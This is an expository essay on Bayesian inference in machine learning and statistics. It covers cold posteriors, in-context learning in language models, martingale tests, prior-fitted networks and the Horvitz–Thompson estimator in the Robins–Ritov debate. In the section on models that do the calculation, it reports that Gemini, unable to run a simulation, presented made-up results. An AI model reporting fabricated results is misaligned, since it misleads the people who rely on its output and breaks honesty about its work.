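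Other explanations are that the usual normal priors on the weights are bad, that training on flipped and cropped copies of the photographs distorts the likelihood, and that the sampling was still inaccurate. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Lorenzo Noci and colleagues produced the effect with any one of the selection of data, the altered copies or the prior, so there may be no single cause. Changing the prior has also given mixed results, as priors based on data seemed to weaken the effect in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones.

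*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, follows the training data less closely than it should. In the regression example, an assumed noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 0.1 gave an estimate of 1. If the noise variance is really 0.1, the correct estimate is 20/11, or about 1.82, so the original estimate was too low. Keeping the wrong noise variance but raising the likelihood to the tenth power gives exactly the correct estimate. On this account, a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a better model. The drawback is that the analyst finds the better model by checking which temperature predicts best.

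The prediction that exact inference would beat SGD was therefore false for the priors and likelihoods people normally use. This need not conflict with the close match Mingard and colleagues found, because they counted only networks that got every training example right. Their Bayesian calculation assumes that no example is mislabelled, which is roughly equivalent to sharpening the evidence without limit. SGD can therefore resemble Bayesian inference under that strict likelihood and still predict better than the standard posterior for the same network.

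## Language models learning from examples in the prompt

A network can also learn after its training has ended. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", a large language model such as GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt never states the task, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. It surprised them because GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, where such lists are rare.

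### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that every document in the training text has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, a nationality often follows a name. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with the examples in a prompt. The prior is how common each concept is in the training text, and the model's forecast is

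P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(concept | prompt) × P(next word | concept, prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts.

Suppose that 99% of documents follow a name with an occupation and 1% with a nationality, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under nationality as under occupation. The probability of nationality is then 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three, so the model switches from "a physicist" to "Polish" after a few examples.

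The proof is hard mainly because prompts don't look like the training text. In a biography, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", and such odd joins between examples could favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require each example to favour the right concept over every rival by more than the joins can favour that rival. If an example favours the right concept by a factor of 10 on average and the joins favour a rival by at most a factor of 4, the odds improve by a factor of at least 2.5 per example, or almost 10,000 over ten examples. If the joins could favour a rival by a factor of 20, the proof would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

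The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that text. The text must be generated by hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the words and each state depends only on the previous one. The separator between examples, such as a new line, must not be much more typical of one concept than another. Under these conditions, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

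Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The networks failed to learn from examples when the training text had only one concept, and when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text. A Bayesian would expect the second failure, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

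Other results were harder to explain with this theory. Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted the artificial text equally well but scored 81% and 85% on the prompts, although the theory's predictions depend only on how well a model fits the text. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order of the same four examples.

### A test that needs no prior

The proposal is hard to check directly because nobody can write down the prior over concepts that GPT-3 may have acquired, but some predictions follow from every prior. Suppose the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with coin flips or patients in a randomised trial. The next item and the one after it are then equally likely to be a success. The forecast for the later item is the average of the forecasts the model would make after each possible next item, weighted by the probability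 it gives to each. The model's current forecast must therefore equal that average. This is called the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a fair game, in which a player's expected fortune after the next round equals the current one.

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to a success. It would raise this to 0.8 after an imagined success and lower it to 0.6 after a failure. The average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, so the forecast has risen by 0.04 although no information has arrived. The predictor also assigns a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to a success followed by a failure, but 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to a failure followed by a success. No prior over exchangeable data can produce these numbers.

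With a uniform prior, the forecast stays the same on average after another trial. After s successes in n trials, the forecast probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 7/10 after six successes in eight trials. Another success would raise this to 8/11, and a failure would lower it to 7/11. The average, weighted by the forecast probabilities, is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 7.7/11 = 0.70.

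The predictor that fails still defines a probability distribution. Multiplying its forecasts gives 0.56 for two successes, 0.14 and 0.18 for the mixed pairs and 0.12 for two failures, which add up to one. Each forecast follows from this distribution by conditioning, so nobody could make a Dutch book against someone who bet at these odds. The predictor's only defect is that its probabilities depend on the order of the outcomes, as they also do in Kneser–Ney smoothing. By de Finetti's theorem, indifference to order is what a predictor needs to match a Bayesian who has a prior over an unknown, fixed probability.

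Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that any model that forecasts the next word defines a distribution over whole sequences. One could still call this distribution a prior, but like the prior over every possible record of the betting advisers, it always exists, so it doesn't explain how the model learns.

### The first tests

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of GPT-3, and the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They imagined a drug company that is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the results for the other 50. If the model fails the test, its forecast for patient 100 can differ from its forecast for patient 51, although the design of the trial makes the order of the patients irrelevant.

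The researchers used three kinds of data: flips of a biased coin, numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and records of whether patients had a fever and an invented disease. The prompts stated that the observations were independent. After showing a model 20 to 100 observations, they had it continue the series many times and compared the earlier part of each continuation with the later part. A model failed the test if the difference was larger than an exact Bayesian calculation would produce by chance.

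With coins, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. More models failed when it was twice as long. At ten times the length, Llama 2 and Mistral kept drifting upwards. When the bell curve had a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and the numbers that GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who believed the prompt would generate numbers with a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to the variance of 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

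Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They acknowledged that long continuations are a harsh test, since a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step continuations. They also suspected that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, contributed to the failures, because the two models that had received it generally did worst. Training a small GPT-3 further on similar data helped, but the model still failed some checks.

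These results refute a stronger claim than the one Xie and colleagues made, because a hidden Markov model can depend on order too. But Falck and colleagues point out that the assumptions in Xie and colleagues' proof make the hidden Markov model behave much like an exchangeable one. They also mention a rival explanation, based on proofs that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can carry out ridge regression and other standard methods on the examples in a prompt. Ridge regression has its own prior, but that prior needn't be related to concepts in the training text.

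### What a failure costs

A model that fails the test isn't exactly Bayesian, but its forecasts may still be good. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring how much accuracy a model loses by departing from the Bayesian forecast. They use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the Bayesian forecast is 0.70 and the model's is 0.74, the model's log loss is higher by 0.006 bits per item on average.

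They tested two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on sequences of random symbols. With two possible symbols, after 256 symbols, the model with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits more than a Bayesian would, and the one with 14 billion lost 0.011 bits more. Both figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, which prevents infinite losses. These extra losses are small, but the larger model's is still about four times the loss of about 0.003 bits that a Bayesian incurs at that stage by not knowing the true probabilities.

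Qwen's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples. This comparison rules out only a weak alternative, because observed frequencies fail on unseen symbols, as they did on unseen words.

Chlon and colleagues also propose a remedy, averaging the forecasts over several orders of the same examples. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.70, and the model gives 0.90 with one order and 0.50 with another. The expected losses of these two forecasts exceed that of the Bayesian forecast by 0.22 and 0.12 bits, or 0.17 on average, while the average forecast is 0.70 and has no extra loss. They prove that averaging never raises the expected loss, provided that the order is irrelevant. They traced the dependence on order to the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks where each word stands.

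In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested expected heads too often before seeing any flips. Most models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt described a different bias, but examples of flips moved the forecasts in the right direction. They then fitted a rule that starts with prior counts of heads and tails, as a Bayesian would, and multiplies all earlier counts by a fixed factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 gives the exact Bayesian update for a coin with a fixed bias. The best-fitting factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. With the 0.88 they found for Llama 3.1, all the flips seen so far never have a combined weight of more than about eight flips.

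This rule passes the martingale test, which shows that passing doesn't prove a prior exists. With a factor of 0.5 and a start of one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the forecast for heads is 0.50. It moves to 0.75 after a head or 0.25 after a tail, which average 0.50. The average also matches the current forecast at every later step. Yet the rule gives the sequence tails, heads, heads a probability of 7.8% and heads, heads, tails only 4.7%.

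Gupta and colleagues attribute the models' errors mainly to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The factors below 1 mean that the models gave recent flips more weight, which would suggest faulty updating if the coin were fixed. But their coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought that coins might change would do the same.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one flip at a time. If 25 are heads, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip a 26/102, or 25.5%, chance of heads. Small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. A different prior probably doesn't explain these errors, because after 100 flips most reasonable priors give nearly the same forecast.

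Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the probabilities the model gives each option shouldn't change on average. The averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and so did further training with a penalty for inconsistency. The researchers note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

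Models can also learn whether order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, so order mattered, and shuffling did change the predictions. The martingale test assumes exchangeable data, so it would be the wrong test for the second experiment.

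A more general version of the test applies whenever someone updates on evidence. A Bayesian's expected belief after seeing the evidence equals the belief beforehand, so the starting belief doesn't predict the average change. If a model that starts above 50% ends higher on average, and one that starts below 50% ends lower, its reasoning is reinforcing its first guess. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this pattern to measure what it calls belief entrenchment.

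### Models that do the calculation

These tests mostly examine forecasts that a model makes immediately. Many newer models can write out their reasoning first, and Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that this makes a large difference.

The researchers first tested coherence by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 for the probabilities of related events. For example, a film can't be more likely to score 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. In almost every comparison, more than half of the sets of answers broke a rule of probability when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

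They then gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt contained the prior and every probability needed to work out the posterior. Without written reasoning, all five open models they tested ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian who chose the experiments did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

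A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihood. Gemini's response called for a simulation, but the model had no way to run one and reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian. This is approximation in the ordinary sense Levy described.

The result is good evidence that current models can use Bayes' theorem. It doesn't show that their immediate forecasts have an implicit prior, because the prompt supplied the prior and the model applied it explicitly.

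### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Samuel Müller and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2022 and trained networks to make Bayesian forecasts directly. Their prior-fitted networks learn only from data simulated from a prior that the designers choose.

For example, the program might draw a coin's bias from a uniform prior, flip the coin twice and train the network to predict the second flip from the first. Coins biased towards heads are more likely to land heads first, so two thirds of the simulated coins that start with heads land heads again. After a first head, the network minimises its log loss by forecasting a 2/3 chance of another, which is also the Bayesian forecast, (1 + 1)/(1 + 2). It never has to calculate a posterior, because the simulated flips already occur in the right proportions.

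TabPFN, the best-known example, does this for tables. Its designers trained it on a huge number of simulated tables. Given a real table, such as the records of past patients, and a new row with a missing entry, it predicts that entry without changing its weights. Aswadi and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for small tables.

They also show how to recover the prior that such a network has learned. Starting from an empty prompt, the network generates a long run of flips, and the researchers record the share of heads. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of shares, which is the network's implicit prior. Starting from observed flips instead gives the posterior. For a network trained on coins with a uniform prior, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior was close to the correct Beta(6, 28).

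This gives more information than a single forecast. A uniform prior gives the same forecast, 0.70, after 6 successes in 8 trials and after 699 in 998, but the long-run shares of successes would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

The recovered prior can differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network is trained only on a fixed list of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform distribution. If the list is short, the network learns the list as its prior. If the list is long enough, it learns the uniform distribution, even though remembering the list would predict the training data better. At intermediate lengths, it first learns the uniform distribution and later switches to the list. Others had reported these effects, and Aswadi and colleagues confirmed them by examining the recovered priors. The effects are hard to reconcile with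 Xie and colleagues' assumption that a model fits its training distribution exactly, since here the prior a network acquires also depends on how its training proceeds.

Prior-fitted networks nearly pass the martingale test. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them widely, had such networks add their own predictions to the data. On average, their forecasts narrowed slightly over the first few steps, as if the added predictions contained new information, and then stabilised.

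Making a network ignore the order of the rows it has already seen wouldn't be enough to prevent this failure. The predictor that moved from 0.70 to 0.80 or 0.60 failed after seeing at most one item, when there was no order to ignore.

A related test compares columns instead of rows. Suppose a network gives a borrower a 10% chance of defaulting when it doesn't know whether the borrower has a job. It also gives the borrower an 80% chance of having a job, and a chance of defaulting of 5% with a job and 40% without one. The weighted average of the last two forecasts is 12%, which contradicts the first. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) found that networks of this type contradict themselves in this way. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that they fail the martingale test, but it does show that training on simulated data doesn't guarantee coherence. For a related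 kind of network, researchers have recommended averaging the forecasts over random orders, as Chlon and colleagues do for language models.

The question matters in practice because people want to know how uncertain an estimate is. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that these networks don't provide this uncertainty for quantities such as an average. They propose recovering it from the learned forecasts with a martingale posterior, which uses imagined future data much as Aswadi and colleagues do. *TabMGP* (2025) builds such a posterior from TabPFN's forecasts, and *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) uses the method to estimate treatment effects.

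If the forecasts come from a Bayesian model, the procedure returns that model's posterior. Without a known prior, it still gives a well-defined answer as long as the forecasts satisfy the martingale property at every step. *TabMGP* assumes they do, and *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* argues that anyone who relies on this assumption should check it first.

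## The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Anyone who estimates a treatment effect has missing data, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Survey statisticians have long dealt with a simpler version of the problem, in which they choose at random whom to observe and know each person's chance of being picked. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard method for it in 1952.

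Suppose a health service wants to know what share of 1,000 people carry an infection. Half live in a town and half in remote villages, where testing costs more, so a lottery gives each townsperson a 90% chance of a test and each villager a 10% chance. The true infection rates are 20% in the town and 80% in the villages, or 50% overall. If the numbers of tests and positive results exactly match their expected values, 90 of the 450 tested townspeople and 40 of the 50 tested villagers are positive. That is 130 of the 500 people tested, or 26%.

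The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each result by the person's chance of being tested. A positive townsperson then counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 people and a positive villager as 10. The total is 100 + 400 = 500 infected people out of 1,000, which is correct. If Y is 1 for an infected person, R is 1 for a tested person and π is the chance of a test, the estimate is the average of RY/π over all n people. Each term equals Y/π with probability π and zero otherwise, so its expected value is Y whatever the infection rates are.

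A Bayesian who knows where people live also gets the right answer without weights. With a uniform prior on each rate, the posterior means are 91/452 = 20.1% for the town and 41/52 = 78.8% for the villages. The town and the villages each have half the population, so the overall estimate is 49.5%.

### Too many groups

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov devised a problem in 1997 in which this Bayesian solution fails because there are so many groups that almost no two people share one. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version with 1,000 people and 100,000 characteristics for each. Even 300 yes-or-no characteristics define about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups. The chance that a person is tested is a known function of their characteristics and is never below some positive number δ.

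Let θ be the infection rate in a person's group. Someone who tests positive contributes π × θ to the likelihood, someone who tests negative contributes π × (1 − θ), and someone who isn't tested contributes 1 − π. The chances of being tested are known, so they multiply the likelihood by the same factor whatever the infection rates are, and that factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. If the prior on the rates doesn't depend on these chances, the posterior doesn't either.

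To see how this can go wrong, suppose half of the groups have a 90% chance of a test and half have a 10% chance, with no visible pattern. The infection rates could follow either of these two cases.

| | Rate where the chance is 90% | Rate where the chance is 10% | Average among the tested | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Case 2 | 20% | 80% | 26% | 50% |

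In both cases, about half of the people are tested and 26% of those test positive. Since no two people share a group, the data look the same in both cases unless you use each person's chance of being tested. Any estimate that ignores these chances therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and in at least one it must typically be wrong by 12 percentage points or more. Testing more people doesn't help while the groups still far outnumber them. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) prove the general result with the same construction in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, using chances of 3/4 and 1/4.

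The weighted estimate can distinguish the two cases. The mean of (RY/π)² equals the mean of θ/π, which is at most 1/δ, so the variance of the estimate is at most 1/(nδ). With 1,000 people and δ = 0.1, the standard error is therefore at most 0.1. It is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Robins and Wasserman also give a 95% confidence interval that is valid at every sample size and for every set of rates, so it needs no prior, like the guarantee for the betting advisers. But the interval is very wide. With δ = 0.1, it extends 43 percentage points on either side of the estimate for 1,000 people and 4.3 points for 100,000.

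A Bayesian's estimate depends on the prior. Suppose there are a million equally large groups whose rates have independent uniform priors. The overall rate then has a 95% prior probability of lying between 49.94% and 50.06%, and if 1,000 people from different groups all tested positive, the estimate would rise only to 50.02%. A more sensible prior treats the groups as similar, with an unknown common average. A Bayesian with this prior learns the average from the people tested and reports about 26%, with a posterior standard deviation of 2 points. In the second case, this estimate is 12 standard deviations from the truth. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues that a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs should use roughly this estimate.

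*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that the theorem's proof makes the groups smaller as the sample grows. If the number of groups is instead fixed and every group eventually has many tested people, the Bayesian gets the right answer, as with the town and the villages. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that when the chances are unknown, no method is reliable for every set of rates. The advantage of weighting is therefore clearest in surveys and randomised trials, where the chances are known because somebody chose them.

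### An estimate of 200%

No prior can produce the weighted estimate as a posterior mean, because the estimate can exceed 1 and the posterior mean of a rate always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a sample has five people and the only positive result comes from someone who had a 10% chance of being tested. The estimated infection rate is then 10/5 = 2, or 200%. In a simulated sample of 1,000 described in *Comment* (2008), one person's estimated chance of being observed was below 1 in 17,000. A single positive result with that chance would put the estimated rate above 17.

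No unbiased method can avoid impossible answers if the lottery might pick nobody. If everyone is infected, an estimate that averages 1 and never exceeds 1 must always equal 1. Likewise, if nobody is infected, an estimate that averages 0 and is never negative must always equal 0. But an empty sample looks the same in both situations, so the estimate would have to equal both 1 and 0 for the same data.

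The statistician Debabrata Basu made fun of the method with a story about a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. The lottery picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total weight is 100/99 times Sambo's weight. That would be right if the elephants' weights were proportional to their chances of being picked, which would make Sambo 4,851 times as heavy as each of the others. The estimator is still unbiased, because it multiplies the weight of any other elephant by 4,900 on the rare occasions when the lottery picks one.

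Statisticians have better versions of this estimator. Dividing by the sum of the weights of the people tested, instead of by n, keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces a small bias. Robins and Wasserman recommend fitting a model in which the log odds of infection depend on some of the characteristics and on 1/π, then averaging the fitted rates over the whole population. These rates can't exceed 1, and a Bayesian can fit the same model.

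### Priors that know the design

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian approach. According to Robins and Wasserman, one of his proposals was to replace each person's record with the single number RY/π (0, 1.11 or 10 in the example) and to model those numbers directly. A vague prior on how often each value occurs then gives a posterior mean close to the weighted estimate. Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data. They also object that the chances π, which had dropped out of the likelihood, reappear only because they are part of the new numbers.

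Sims also argued that the likelihood seems uninformative only because the prior doesn't give similar groups similar rates. This is a good answer when there are one or two characteristics. But with 300 independent yes-or-no characteristics, each equally likely to be yes or no, two random people differ on about 150 of them, and a person's closest match among 5,000 others would differ on about 120. Robins and Wasserman conclude that the rates would have to be extremely smooth for neighbours to help, and that assuming so much smoothness introduces a large bias.

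Robins and Wasserman add a reply that Sims did not spell out, which is to choose a prior on the rates that depends on the chances. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, had already derived estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson by extending the model of how the data arise. Ritov and colleagues followed their suggestion and built a prior in which the rate in a group with chance π has mean

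e^(τ/π) / (1 + e^(τ/π)),

where τ is unknown. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to τ brings down a factor of 1/π for each person tested. The best τ therefore makes the weighted total of the observed results equal the weighted total of the fitted rates. The second total, divided by n, is close to the fitted average for the whole population, so the Bayesian estimate is close to the weighted one.

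In the example, the weighted total of the results is 500, and the fitted rates match it only if τ is zero. The fitted rate is then 50% for everyone, which is right for the population as a whole but wrong for both halves, whose true rates are 20% and 80%. Ritov and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. Their prior estimates the overall average well, but even with unlimited data it can't be relied on to give the average among people with a high chance of a test. A Bayesian who uses such a prior for every question will therefore answer some of them badly.

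Robins and Wasserman call building such priors "frequentist pursuit". They see nothing wrong with it but ask why anyone should build a prior to reproduce an estimate that a simple formula already gives.

### Is independence a neutral assumption?

That criticism would settle the matter if real beliefs never linked the rates to the chances. In *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014) use the example of a health insurer to argue that independence is often reasonable. The insurer wants to know what share of its members will have a heart attack next year and has data on 300 risk factors. A general epidemiologist has followed 5,000 patients, oversampling those he thought were at high risk. The insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to analyse the data. The sampling chances reflect only a non-expert's opinions, so learning them doesn't change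 the expert's beliefs about the risks. Someone who knows less than the epidemiologist can question him until he has nothing left to teach about the risks, after which the chances add no information either.

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) takes the opposite view, for Bayesian reasons. Linero considers the selection bias, which is the average among the people tested minus the true average. It equals the covariance between people's rates and their chances of being tested, divided by the average chance. In the example, the covariance is −0.12 and the average chance is 0.5, so the bias is −0.24, or 26% minus 50%.

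Suppose the rates have independent uniform priors and don't depend on the chances. A high chance is then as likely to go with a high rate as with a low one, and over many groups the products nearly cancel. The prior standard deviation of the selection bias is 0.16 with two groups, 0.023 with a hundred and 0.0002 with a million. A bias of −0.24 is therefore unremarkable with two groups, but it is about ten standard deviations from zero with a hundred and about a thousand with a million. Linero calls this "prior dogmatism". He points out that the selection bias is a fact about who gets tested, so recording more characteristics shouldn't make anyone more certain that it is zero.

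Linero's simulations estimate the effect of an exposure, such as the dose of a drug, from 200 people with 1,000 characteristics each. With independent priors, the 95% intervals contained the true effect in 12% of the simulations in one setting with selection bias and in none in another. A prior that linked the characteristics' effects on the outcome to their effects on the exposure raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Without selection bias, the independent prior's error was about a quarter smaller than the linked prior's. Linero also found that independence does less harm when a few underlying factors explain most of the characteristics, because there are then effectively fewer groups.

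The heart expert's position differs slightly from that of Linero's dogmatic analyst. The expert expects the rates and chances to be correlated, because the epidemiologist has read the same literature. An independent prior can allow for this if its average rate is higher for people with more risk factors. But the expert is also wrong about some risks, and those mistakes may happen to correlate with the epidemiologist's choices. Under an independent prior with very many groups, that correlation normally has almost no probability. It is hard to see how even an expert could justify such certainty.

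Bayesians can reply that they expect to do well according to their own prior. Ritov and colleagues confirm this by proving that when an estimator like Horvitz–Thompson is reliable for every set of rates, a Bayesian estimate is reliable for a collection of rates that has probability one under its own prior. With a million groups, however, the second case in the table has almost no probability under the independent prior. An analyst could easily spot this case, because sorting the results by chance of a test shows 20% positive in one half and 80% in the other. The Bayesian calculation with an independent prior doesn't use that comparison.

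Only some design-based priors are plausible as beliefs. It is reasonable to believe that rates may vary with the chance of a test in some unknown, fairly smooth way, especially when the person who set the chances knew something about the outcome. In the example, a Bayesian with this prior estimates a separate rate for each chance and so gets 20%, 80% and 50% all right. But nobody believes that the log odds of infection are proportional to 1/π, and that prior is a device for copying the estimator. Linero compared similar options in a simulation with known chances. Letting the outcome depend on the chance through a flexible curve gave about the same coverage as adding 1/π and generally smaller errors, so in this simulation the more believable prior was also more accurate.

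Some surveys give no reason to expect a link between the sampling chances and the outcome. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university that uses everything it knows about its students to decide whom to survey about their academic interests. A statistician who wants to know only how many of the students are firstborn has no reason to change a prior after seeing the sampling chances. In that case, the independent prior is an honest belief, and the selection bias is probably small. But if that belief is wrong, the weighted estimate is still protected, unlike the Bayesian one.

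Ritov's later paper extends the criticism to other problems with more unknowns than observations. He accepts Wald's theorem but says the prior it yields depends on the loss and on the procedure one wants to match. A prior that has to change with each question about the same data can't describe beliefs about the world. Ritov calls the resulting methods "frequentist procedures using Bayesian technique". The criticism is fair for the 1/π prior, but it applies less well to Linero's flexible curve, which is a prior about the rates themselves and would be the same whichever average one wanted to estimate.

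### Correcting the posterior

Many statisticians now leave the prior alone and correct the posterior afterwards. Yiu, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Semiparametric posterior corrections*, start with draws from an ordinary posterior. To each draw they add the average over all n people of

R(Y − m)/π,

plus a term that adjusts for how common each group is, where m is the rate that the draw gives to the person's group. If the model is right about the rates, the errors Y − m average out and the correction is close to zero. If it is wrong where few people get tests, the weights show this.

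Suppose a draw puts everyone's rate at 26%. Among the 450 tested townspeople, the errors Y − 0.26 add up to 90 − 117 = −27, and dividing by 0.9 gives −30. Among the 50 tested villagers, they add up to 40 − 13 = 27, and dividing by 0.1 gives 270. The correction is (−30 + 270)/1,000 = 0.24, which moves the estimate from 26% to 50%.

For each draw, Yiu and colleagues replace the plain average with one that gives people new random weights, a procedure called the Bayesian bootstrap, so that the corrected draws also have a suitable spread. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 2 percentage points to about 5. They prove that if the original model meets certain accuracy conditions, the corrected 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time in large samples. They applied the method to a Bayesian model built from regression trees and tested it on data from a 2016 competition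 in estimating causal effects. It gave the best estimates and intervals, and was the only method to reach the stated coverage in all the simulated settings.

The approach has spread quickly. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) adopts it because a prior designed for one quantity often can't be reused for another quantity or model. *Bayesian Semiparametric Causal Inference* (2025) instead builds the correction into the model, and reports a stronger guarantee when parts of the model are wrong. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) applies it to networks trained on simulated data, like those in the last section. In one of its examples, the uncorrected draws are pulled towards one half, and correcting either the draws or the prior removes most of the error.

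A corrected posterior is arguably no longer a posterior. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) proves that its corrected posterior is centred exactly on a standard frequentist estimate, the ordinary model's prediction plus the weighted correction. The corrected estimates can also fall outside the possible range. If the model's rate is 50% for everyone in the sample of five, and the other four get no test, the correction adds 10 × 0.5/5 = 1 and the estimate becomes 150%, which no prior could give. The method's guarantee comes from the weights, but the Bayesian part may still be useful. Yiu and colleagues suggest that their method did so well in the competition because the Bayesian model's uncertainty carries through the correction and steadies the estimates, an effect classical methods can't use.

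Robins and colleagues describe another compromise, in which the Bayesian is allowed to see only a chosen summary of the data that involves the chances. This is close to Sims's first proposal, except that the restriction is deliberate. It protects against the failure but gives up the principle that a Bayesian uses all the evidence.

### A model without a likelihood

In the Robins–Ritov problem the likelihood is easy to write down, but it leaves out the sampling probabilities. In the debate under *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Ilya Shpitser, the commenter who mentioned the causal-discovery algorithm FCI, gave an example in which the likelihood is hard to write down. His model has four continuous variables, and all we know about them is that A is independent of B and C is independent of D.

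FCI needs only tests of independence. Suppose the tests find those two independences, and every other pair is associated. If C caused A, then B, which is associated with C, would normally be associated with A. It isn't, so C doesn't cause A. If A caused C, then D, which is associated with A, would normally be associated with C. It isn't, so A doesn't cause C. The same reasoning rules out causation in both directions for the other three associated pairs, so each of the four pairs must share a hidden common cause. This assumes that no two influences cancel exactly, but it doesn't require a formula for the joint distribution of the four variables.

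A Bayesian needs such a formula for every distribution that the model allows, and a prior over those distributions. This is manageable for yes-or-no variables. The probabilities of the 16 combinations of values must sum to one and satisfy one equation for each of the two independences, which leaves 13 free numbers. For continuous variables, each independence has to hold at every pair of values, so a density has to satisfy infinitely many equations. Shpitser didn't know how to describe all the densities that satisfy them.

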